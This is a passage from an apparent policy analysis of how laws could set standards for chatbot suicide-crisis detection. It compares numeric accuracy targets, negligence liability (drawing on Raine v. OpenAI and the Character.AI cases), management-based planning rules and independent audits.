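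### Retesting until lucky

An operator can also exploit chance. Suppose the law requires a detector to flag at least 95 of 100 at-risk test conversations, and the detector's true sensitivity is 92%. On average it will miss eight conversations, but it passes if it misses five or fewer. If each miss is independent, the probability of passing is the sum, over *k* = 0 to 5 misses, of:

(number of ways to choose *k* conversations from 100) × 0.08^*k* × 0.92^(100 − *k*)

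The sum is about 0.18, so the detector passes by luck about 18% of the time. The probability that it fails five attempts in a row is 0.82^5, or about 0.37. An operator that can try five times, with new conversations each time, will pass at least once about 63% of the time. With ten attempts, the figure is 86%.

| True sensitivity | Chance of passing one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in five |
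|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 26% |
| 92% | 18% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 99% |
| 97% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A company could do this without submitting a false figure. It could commission five laboratories and submit the best report, or run new samples privately until one came out well. If all five attempts used the same conversations, the results would vary less, but the company could study its misses between attempts and correct for them.

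The remedy is one scheduled attempt, run by the state or a laboratory it appoints, so that the operator can't choose which result to report. But a detector with a true sensitivity of exactly 95%, which meets the standard, would fail a single attempt 38% of the time. The state would then have to decide whether to take the chatbot offline until the next test, which would punish the operator for bad luck, or leave it online, which would weaken the requirement. An operator that fixed its detector in March might also have to wait until autumn to prove it.

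More test conversations would reduce the role of luck. With 1,000 at-risk conversations and a pass mark of 950, a detector with 92% sensitivity would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts, and one with 97% would almost always pass. A detector at exactly 95% would still fail nearly half the time, so operators would have to aim a few points above the legal target. Writing the test would take one clinician about 25 weeks at an hour per conversation.

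## Would a duty of reasonable care work better?

Under a duty of reasonable care, nobody has to set an accuracy target in advance. Most businesses in the United States already owe this duty under the law of negligence, which lets people sue for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The chatbot laws that require "reasonable" methods are based on the same idea.

### How a court would judge a missed crisis

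Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts, the detector doesn't flag the message, and the user dies by suicide a week later. To win a negligence case, the family must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the operator owed this user some care. A company generally has to avoid creating risks for others, but it has no general duty to rescue someone from a danger it did not create. If the chatbot's replies deepened the user's despair, the family can argue that the operator created the risk. If the chatbot only failed to detect the crisis, they need another basis for the duty, such as a special relationship like the one between a hospital and its patient. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. An operator could compare its chatbot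 to those counsellors. The family could reply that the legislature has since required chatbot operators to make such referrals.

Breach means the operator took less care than a reasonable operator would have. The family usually has to name a precaution the operator should have taken, such as a lower threshold or a second check. A single miss does not prove a breach, because even a careful operator's detector misses some cases.

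To prove causation, a family must show that the precaution would probably have prevented the death. Many claims about a missing hotline message could fail on this point. Ross and colleagues assumed that follow-up calls reduce suicide attempts by 17%. If they reduced deaths by the same proportion, a call would have saved about one in six of those who died without one. The usual standard of proof is more than 50%, so the family would lose unless they had evidence that this particular person would have responded. Some states compensate people for a lost chance of survival below 50%, but mostly in medical malpractice cases. An operator could therefore carelessly omit a precaution that would save many lives across all its users and still win each case.

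Courts also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions, for example when a hospital had custody of the patient or when the defendant's wrongdoing had made the person suicidal.

Damage means a loss that the law compensates, such as a death or an injury. A user who has suicidal thoughts for a night, gets no referral, and then recovers usually has no claim, so most misses never reach a court.

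### Is the lower threshold required?

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

For an operator choosing between points A and B, the burden of choosing B is the harm from its extra false positives, and the benefit is the harm prevented by missing fewer cases. On the hypothetical general platform, reasonable care therefore requires B, the more sensitive point, only if a miss is more than about 60 times as harmful as a false positive. On the mental-health app, the threshold is about six times.

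A duty of reasonable care has an advantage over a fixed sensitivity target because a court could accept point A from the general platform but fault the mental-health app for using it. The court could also distinguish between responses. Under the earlier assumptions about a weak hotline message, preventing one death might take about a million unneeded messages. At $13 million per life, which is close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses, the messages are worth sending if each does less than about $13 of harm. A hotline banner almost certainly does less harm than that, but a mistaken notice to a parent might do more.

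Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and the jurors weigh the harms informally. The result also depends on whose burden the court considers. Lowering a threshold costs the operator almost nothing, because users bear most of the harm of false positives. If a court counted only the operator's expenses, every reduction in the threshold would seem justified, even one that made the detector flag everyone.

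### When the whole industry lags

An operator might defend its detector by showing that competitors use the same kind. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), writing that courts "must in the end say what is required." Two tugs without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand held the owners responsible because a reliable set was cheap and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device.

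Industry custom is still evidence of what counts as reasonable care. If no company can reliably detect passive ideation, it is hard to call one company careless for failing to. But an operator that relied on a keyword filter could not win simply by showing that its rivals used them too. The family could show that Ash already has a language model check its classifier's flags, or that a prompted model can sort a thousand posts for about a dollar. A court can fault a whole industry, at least when it has evidence that something better was available, while a target benchmarked against existing tools cannot.

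### Raine v. OpenAI

Courts have not yet settled how these principles apply to chatbots. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who did not yet know whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of negligence and strict product liability, both for defective design and for failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never ended the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations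 about self-harm.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the lawsuit, it blamed Adam's misuse of the platform, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

If both sides' figures are correct, the system detected the risk often and made many referrals. The dispute is then about what else a careful operator would have done. A sensitivity target would not help resolve it, because OpenAI could have met the target and still responded badly.

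In February 2026, a California court grouped Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that his family alleges ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

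A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If courts agree, the families could claim negligence but not strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. One of California's tests for a defect resembles Hand's comparison, but once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under that test, OpenAI would have to justify its threshold, whereas in a negligence case the family would have to show that the threshold was unreasonable.

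Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an early 2026 analysis, found that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and that no general theory of duty had emerged from the other cases.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his death. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause or dismiss the case in favour of a state lawsuit over the mother's death, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling addressed whether the two cases could run in parallel, not whether OpenAI had been careless.

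### The Character.AI cases

The most informative ruling so far came in a case against Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character.AI argued that the complaint identified no legal duty, that product liability does not cover services or ideas, and that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces these arguments from the company's motion.

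In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, but lawyers disagree about what she decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read the ruling as holding that Character.AI is a product, because the alleged harm came from its design. Mondaq says the question remained open. The difference is smaller than it looks, because at that stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true. Conway allowed Garcia to try to prove a design defect but did not find that there was one.

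In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court will decide in her case whether Character.AI was negligent.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A coalition of state attorneys general then told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their notice also cites a lawsuit by Kentucky. The bankruptcy exposes a weakness of any standard that relies on damages, because a small operator that could not pay damages for one death has less reason to prevent a second.

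### The states' lawsuits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it. The states also allege that some safeguards are easy to get around and that OpenAI released models without enough safety testing.

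According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

A state suing OpenAI for deception might win by showing that the company's public statements were misleading, without having to prove, as in a negligence claim, that a better detector would have saved a particular person. But the judgment might do little to establish how well a detector has to work, and an operator could respond by making fewer promises and leaving its detector unchanged.

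Lawsuits can change products before any court rules. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls a month later. The publicity and the threat of legislation probably contributed to these changes too.

### Safer not to know

A negligence case depends heavily on what the operator knew. Once a lawsuit begins, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. A report showing that a detector misses 200 of every 1,000 at-risk conversations would help them prove that the operator knew of the problem, but an operator that never reads unflagged conversations has no such report.

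US school districts have made similar allegations about social media. In court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, they alleged that Meta had stopped an internal study after it found that people felt less depressed and anxious when they left Facebook for a week. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

Courts also hold companies responsible for risks they should have known about, so failing to test can itself be negligent. But a family that sues then has to reconstruct what the tests would have found, perhaps years later and for a version of the chatbot that no longer exists.

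Companies can also have lawyers supervise safety research, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the results secret. In October 2025, a District of Columbia judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. Engineers who receive such advice may stop recording the figures they need to improve a detector.

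Even an honest cost comparison can hurt a company in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of car accidents. They tended to award higher punitive damages when the manufacturer had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. An operator that followed Hand's formula and carefully worked out whether point A or point B did less harm might likewise look callous to a jury for putting a figure on a life.

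When a family settles confidentially, other operators don't learn what the company did wrong, and the next judge has no decision to build on. The family may still have good reasons to settle, including money, privacy and the wish to avoid a trial about their child's last weeks.

### Referring everyone

Courts see cases about people the detector missed, because their families may sue. They almost never see false positives, because a user who was shown an unneeded hotline message has no reason to sue unless the mistake led to something drastic, such as a police visit.

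Suppose, as before, that a false positive does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. On the general platform, the three possible settings compare as follows:

| | Point A | Point B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from misses | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Harm from false positives | 999 | 9,990 | 999,000 |
| Total harm | 20,999 | 14,990 | 999,000 |

Point B does the least harm, but an operator that worried only about lawsuits would look at the first row and flag everything. Operators also have a commercial reason to flag less, because users may leave a chatbot that keeps interrupting them. An operator would probably choose something in between, which might not be close to point B.

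Doctors report a similar response to the threat of lawsuits. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky patients. The figure may overstate the problem because these doctors worked in fields with high insurance costs and were describing their own behaviour. A chatbot operator could likewise avoid risky users by ending every conversation that mentions suicide, which might protect the company while abandoning the user.

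### Judging with hindsight

Courts judge a precaution after the harm has happened, when the harm seems more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much this matters. One group had to decide whether a city should hire someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter to reduce the risk of a flood. A second group saw equivalent evidence, but learned that the city had not hired an operator and that a flood had occurred, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. Both groups were told that a flood risk above 10% justified the precaution.

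In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, but 57% of the second group found it negligent for not doing so. A third group also knew about the flood, but was warned about hindsight and encouraged to consider how events might have turned out differently. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from the second group's.

The effect might be larger for chatbots, because a flood is easier to imagine in advance than one user's death among millions of conversations. Jurors would read a transcript knowing how it ended, so a joke about dying that no clinician would have flagged at the time could look like an obvious warning. The experiment measured individual opinions. Real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together, but there is little reason to expect that to remove the bias.

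A numeric target set before the event would protect operators from this bias, because the outcome could not change whether the detector met the legal standard at the time of the conversation.

### When should a law settle the details?

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court decides afterwards. "At least 95% sensitivity" is a rule, and "reasonable care" is a standard. Kaplow, a legal economist, treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can contain dozens of different targets and a court can apply a standard crudely.

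A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate the problem and choose the answer, but it takes less work to apply. Under a standard, every operator has to pay for advice about what a court might decide, and every court has to work out the answer for itself. A rule is therefore worth the extra initial work if the same decision comes up often enough. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

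Suppose a state spent $6 million on clinicians, test sets and hearings to set a numeric target. Each year, the target would save 200 operators $10,000 each in legal advice and save $100,000 in each of ten disputes. These savings would total $3 million a year and cover the cost of setting the target in two years. If new models or new ways of expressing suicidal thoughts made the target obsolete after one year, it would have cost $3 million more than it saved.

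Operators make legal decisions about suicide detection when they choose a detector and a threshold, which they revise a few times a year, rather than each time a chatbot handles a message. With a few hundred operators, that comes to perhaps a thousand decisions a year, and they differ by platform and response. The case for a detailed rule is therefore weaker than it might seem from the number of messages. But some decisions are the same for every operator. A chatbot should clearly respond to an explicit statement of suicidal intent, and lawmakers can easily require that in advance instead of leaving it to a court.

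A duty of reasonable care also avoids fixing a number while knowledge is poor. A legislature that set an accuracy target for detecting passive ideation now would mostly be guessing, whereas a court deciding a case in 2029 could use whatever evidence existed when the operator acted.

A duty of reasonable care works only if courts decide cases and publish their decisions. Over the years, a series of rulings can make "reasonable care" almost as definite as a rule. Garcia's case settled before a decision, and by December 2026 the Raines had been waiting more than 15 months for one.

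### The fight over "reasonable measures"

Wilson reports that parents in Colorado have objected to flexible phrases such as "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible," which they say let technology companies regulate themselves. Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide in 2020 after becoming addicted to social media, said the wording protects companies from legal consequences, because a company can say that a safeguard is not feasible and leave it out.

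The bill's sponsors replied that the same language already applies to landlords and to companies that hold consumers' private data. They are right that "reasonable" does not legally mean whatever the company prefers. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a court overruled an entire industry. But the parents are right that, in practice, the operator decides what is reasonable until a court rules. A family has to lose someone before it can challenge that decision. "Technically feasible" is also a different test, because a company can argue about whether a safeguard is possible without weighing the harm of leaving it out.

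Advocates of a statutory duty of care want it to close part of this gap. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should require chatbot companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. A federal statute would settle whether companies owe a duty, which families now have to argue state by state. The group also wants companies to show reasonable care by evaluating safety for minors and publishing the results, which would make it harder for them to avoid learning about problems.

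The group's example is a test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably recommend a hotline or professional to teenagers in crisis. The group argues that OpenAI could probably have caught this before launch under such a law. Most of that benefit would come from the required evaluations, since a duty of care alone gives a company a reason to test but does not oblige it to.

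The strongest reason to keep some flexible duty is that products change faster than legislatures can write targets. When most chatbots could only display a banner, a legislature might have set a target for banners. Operators can now also route a conversation to a slower model, alert a trusted contact or ask staff to review it, and a careful operator might need to do any of these. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide after using an AI chatbot, wants stronger rules than Colorado's, but also a framework that evolves with the technology. A duty of care can adapt in this way for conduct that courts can recognise as careless from a transcript, such as ignoring a direct statement of suicidal intent. It is much less suited to choosing a detection threshold, because a judge with one tragic conversation in evidence cannot see the thousands of others that the same threshold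 affected.

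## Would required procedures work better?

Before any lawsuit begins, an inspector can ask how an operator chose its detector's threshold, how many crises it expected to miss at that setting, and what it did about the misses it later found. For this to work, the law must require the operator to plan, test and keep records. This demanding kind of process requirement is usually called management-based regulation (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003).

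Management-based regulation differs from two more familiar approaches. A technology rule specifies what a firm must do, for example by making every chatbot ask the same screening questions. A performance rule, such as a numeric target, specifies the result the firm must achieve. Management-based regulation leaves both decisions to the firm but requires it to analyse its own risks, choose measures to address them, check that the measures work and correct them when they don't. The state inspects the firm's planning and often checks whether the firm carries out its plans.

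The best-known example is HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. A plant lists what could contaminate its food at each stage of production. It finds the points where it can control each hazard, sets a limit for each point and decides how often to check it. When a reading exceeds the limit, the plant has to find the cause, prevent a repeat and keep the affected food off the market. The plant chooses its own limits, but inspectors can read its plan and records.

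A chatbot operator could follow the same steps. Its hazards would include users who write in euphemisms or in a language its classifier handles badly. Its control points would be the classifier, the chat model and any human review. When a clinician confirmed a miss, the operator would have to find out why it happened and look for other users the same fault had affected.

### When planning rules fit

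Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right approach to a problem depends mainly on how cheaply the state can measure results and how similar the firms are.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| Results are costly to measure | Technology rules | Management-based regulation |

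Crisis detection belongs in the bottom right. Showing that a detector has 95% sensitivity on live traffic can take 59,000 conversations. Operators range from Ash, with its two-stage detector, to a small company running a companion bot on an open model, and they replace their models several times a year.

Management-based regulation is an imperfect fit, though. It relies on firms knowing more about their hazards than the state does. A chatbot operator knows its software as a meat processor knows its machines, but it may employ no clinicians and often never learns what happened to a user after the chat. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that the conditions that rule out other standards can make it hard for inspectors to tell what good management is. One part of the task, responding to explicit statements of suicidal intent, is similar enough everywhere for a simple rule.

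### Why an operator might not look

Planning costs money, and an operator may not like what it finds. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs a firm *C*, and carrying out the plan has a payoff of *M*, which the firm learns only after planning. Without a law, the firm plans if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

| | Carrying out the plan pays | Carrying out the plan doesn't pay |
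|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile | No mandate needed | Require firms to carry out plans |
| Planning doesn't look worthwhile | Require planning | Require both |

Requiring firms to act on their plans can stop them from planning at all. Suppose an operator could pay clinicians $50,000 to read conversations that its detector left unflagged. There is a 10% chance that they find an improvement worth $1 million to the company, so the expected payoff is $100,000 and the review is worth doing. Now suppose the law obliges the operator to fix whatever it finds, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix. The expected payoff becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000. The operator does better by not looking. (The chances and payoffs come from an example by Coglianese and Lazer.)

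The law therefore has to require the search as well as the repair, with a penalty large enough to make the search unprofitable to skip. Here, the search costs the operator $150,000 on average, including the clinicians' pay. If the state inspected one operator in ten each year, the fine for skipping it would have to exceed $1.5 million. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the state's SB 1119 as allowing up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation. At that rate, the violation would have to involve more than 300 children to bring a large enough fine.

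Some environmental regulators have tried to encourage firms to audit themselves by promising generally not to use the audits against them. A state could make a similar promise about operators' reviews of missed crises. But if the promise also covered private lawsuits, a bereaved family could lose the best evidence that the operator knew about a fault.

### Chemicals, meat and workplaces

The strongest evidence that planning laws can work comes from laws on toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 US states made manufacturers review how they used these chemicals and plan reductions. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Plants under the laws were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, and they cut their toxic releases by more. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental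 Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts that difference at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* examined state pollution-prevention programmes more broadly and found them associated with releases about 12% lower. The reduction was 24% in states that adopted a programme early but only 5% in those that adopted one late. If that is because early adopters were more committed, chatbot laws might also have less effect as more states copy them.

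Both studies rely on the plants' own reports of their releases. Monitoring can raise or lower the reported amounts, depending on whether regulators can verify them. An operator's count of its own misses has the same weakness, because the more carefully it searches, the more misses it finds and the worse it looks.

Massachusetts required plants to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, probably because using fewer chemicals often saved money. The state's firms used 41% less of these chemicals in 1999 than in 1990, but toxic emissions also fell more than average in many other New England states, which had no comparable laws. Finding missed crises rarely saves an operator money, so a chatbot law that required only a plan would probably achieve less.

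HACCP's record is more mixed. In 2000 and 2001, USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plant had not completed its hazard analysis. Three years after a similar rule began for seafood, most fish processors still had plans that violated it. Yet Salmonella in inspected meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These comparisons have no control group, and USDA also introduced limits on Salmonella, so the declines can't all be credited to the planning rules.

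California's workplace rules offer a closer parallel to a published crisis protocol. Employers must have a written injury-prevention programme. They must also train workers, find and fix hazards, and investigate accidents. The research organisation RAND studied what happened after inspections. In about 5% of them, inspectors cited the employer for failing at these specific duties, and injuries at those businesses fell by more than 20% over the next two years, according to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2*. In another 20%, inspectors cited only the lack of a written programme, with an average penalty of $150, and RAND found no evidence of fewer injuries at those businesses.

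Inspectors did not pick the cited businesses at random, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. RAND's lead researcher, John Mendeloff, called the effects "real, but not very large" in EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*. He thought they were not larger mainly because inspectors often only read the employer's document.

Going further does seem to help. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more in the inspected group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the RAND comparison, although it tests inspections in general and not the written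 programme.

It is less certain how long the gains from planning last. RAND followed injuries for two years, and the meat figures cover only about the first three years of the rules. Firms may make the easy fixes in their first plan and then repeat that plan. Some participants at a conference that Coglianese and Nash describe expected larger gains later, because new information takes time to reach product designers and may matter most when a firm builds its next product. Chatbot operators release new models often, so a useful finding could reach users within months, but a plan would also go out of date faster.

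### When the document becomes the goal

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman explained how a legal duty can turn into paperwork. She studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left unclear what compliance required. Many created visible signs that they took the law seriously, such as an equal-opportunity office or a written policy, whether or not these changed who got hired or promoted.

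Courts can then mistake having procedures for getting results. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to treat an employer's policies and procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Something similar could happen under New York's requirement for "a protocol to take reasonable efforts". If every operator published a protocol with a classifier and a hotline banner, judges might come to regard this as reasonable, even if the classifier missed most passive ideation.

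The law professor Kimberly Krawiec is more pessimistic. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and that they may largely be window dressing. Courts and regulators still treat firms that have these programmes more leniently, so a firm that wants only the leniency will buy the cheapest programme that looks convincing.

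Some procedures do make a difference. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Women and Black employees made broader gains in management after workplaces assigned responsibility for diversity to particular people, such as a committee or a dedicated staff member, than after workplaces introduced diversity training. A crisis protocol might likewise do more if it named the person accountable for missed crises.

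Even people inside a firm find it hard to tell whether its compliance programme works or is only cosmetic. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) points out that prosecutors and courts must judge whether a firm's programme is effective, while the firm's own managers struggle to tell what their compliance spending achieves.

### What an inspector could check

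The operator of the hypothetical general platform handles a million conversations a month with its detector set at point A. In its published protocol, the operator promises a hotline banner for every flag, human review of the most serious cases within an hour, a monthly search for missed cases and a new test after each major update. It also says the protocol follows clinical guidance. The operator could satisfy all these promises on paper.

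| Item | How to satisfy it on paper alone | What an inspector should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Named clinical basis | Cite a well-known suicide scale | The clinicians' names, the rules they approved, and a past case worked through those rules |
| Threshold with recorded reasons | Write a justification afterwards | A dated record of the options, the errors measured at each, and who decided |
| Review of misses | Read a few conversations and report no misses | How staff chose the conversations, every result, and the fix that followed each miss |
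| Retesting after updates | Call most updates "minor" | A log of all changes to the model, prompts and threshold, set against the test dates |
| Human review within an hour | Show a job description and a training certificate | Time stamps for every case, including nights and weekends |
| Crisis referral | Submit a screenshot of the banner | Replies to the inspector's own test messages, sent from ordinary accounts |

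The record that Lyu and colleagues kept is a good model for the second item because an inspector could see who made the decision, what they knew and what evidence was missing. The engineers originally chose the rules' cautious setting for uncertain signs of crisis without a recorded clinical reason. The two clinicians saw the setting's measured drawbacks and three options before deciding to keep it. Both agreed at a meeting in August 2026, and one confirmed the decision in writing in October. Lyu and colleagues also state that they have no evidence that the setting catches crises the alternatives would miss.

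Their system also makes each decision easy to trace, because it records the rule and the facts behind it. A tool checked all 393,216 valid combinations of those facts, but such a check shows only that the rules are consistent with each other. The rules still raised more false crisis alarms than the direct judge did.

The review of misses is the easiest item to make misleading without lying. At point A, the detector misses 200 at-risk conversations and leaves about 998,000 unflagged. If staff read a random 500 of the unflagged conversations each month, they will find no misses about 90% of the time. The operator would have a 30% chance of reporting no misses for a whole year, even though its detector missed 2,400 at-risk conversations.

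A better-designed review would sample conversations where misses are likely. Suppose a second model scores the unflagged conversations, and the 5,000 with the highest scores include 100 of the 200 misses. Reading 500 of those each month would turn up about ten misses. Engineers could learn from these failures, although the review would not measure the detector's sensitivity. The law should therefore specify how the operator selects conversations, and shouldn't reward it for finding few misses.

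A retesting requirement needs a similarly precise trigger. Editing a prompt can change error rates considerably, as Lyu and colleagues found, so an operator that retested only when it launched a new model would miss such changes. Operators could run a quick automated test after every change to a prompt or threshold, and involve clinicians when the change is larger.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) asked the public which metrics would be unreliable signs of effectiveness, and what operators should disclose about testing, improving and monitoring their systems. The number of completed reviews would be one unreliable metric, because it counts reviews whether or not they are useful.

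### Who would do the inspecting?

How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer observe that occasional visits are enough for expensive equipment, which stays in place between them, but that a firm may follow a routine only while someone is watching. A classifier is like equipment in that it stays the same between visits unless the firm updates it. Overnight human review is a routine, so inspectors would learn little about it from an announced daytime visit.

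Chatbots would be easier to inspect than fish processors in one way. The FDA could inspect each processor only about once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line it had selected wasn't running, so inspectors could check only paperwork. A chatbot is always running, so an inspector can send a test message at any hour and then ask for the record of how the system and the staff handled it.

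Regulators would likely have more trouble finding skilled reviewers than getting access to operators. USDA had inspectors in every meat plant under its jurisdiction, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials at its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. One clinician and one engineer spending two weeks on each of 200 chatbot operators would need about eight years. Four such pairs would need two years, and by then most of the plans would describe models no longer in use.

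### Outside auditors

Private auditors could provide some of the missing staff, but New York City's experience with hiring software shows that an audit requirement can produce little. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law requiring employers that screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law does not require any particular audit result. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law also requires.

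The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to be covered, and an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether one was due. The city did little to find out. According to a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies. Chatbot laws could have the same problem where operators decide for themselves whether an exemption covers their product.

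Even when audits take place, they may be too lenient, because auditors who depend on a firm for their next contract have a reason not to upset it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

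The researchers changed the audit system for a random group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most.

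A state could copy most of this for chatbots by charging operators a fee, choosing the auditors itself and having a second team reread some of the conversations the auditors read. Rereading is less conclusive than measuring smoke again, because two clinicians may disagree in good faith. But clinicians agree often enough on whether a user has expressed suicidal ideation that an auditor who regularly overlooked it would stand out.

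The July 2026 version of SB 1119 included part of this idea. It required operators to assess the risks to children, using evidence that included data from actual use, and to undergo yearly independent audits. The attorney general had until January 2028 to write the audit rules, and audits would begin 180 days after that, so the first might not start until late June 2028. The rules could specify who chooses and pays the auditor. The audit reports would go to the attorney general and stay confidential, although researchers could get access under certain conditions. Confidentiality may encourage operators to be frank with auditors, but parents could not use the reports to compare chatbots.

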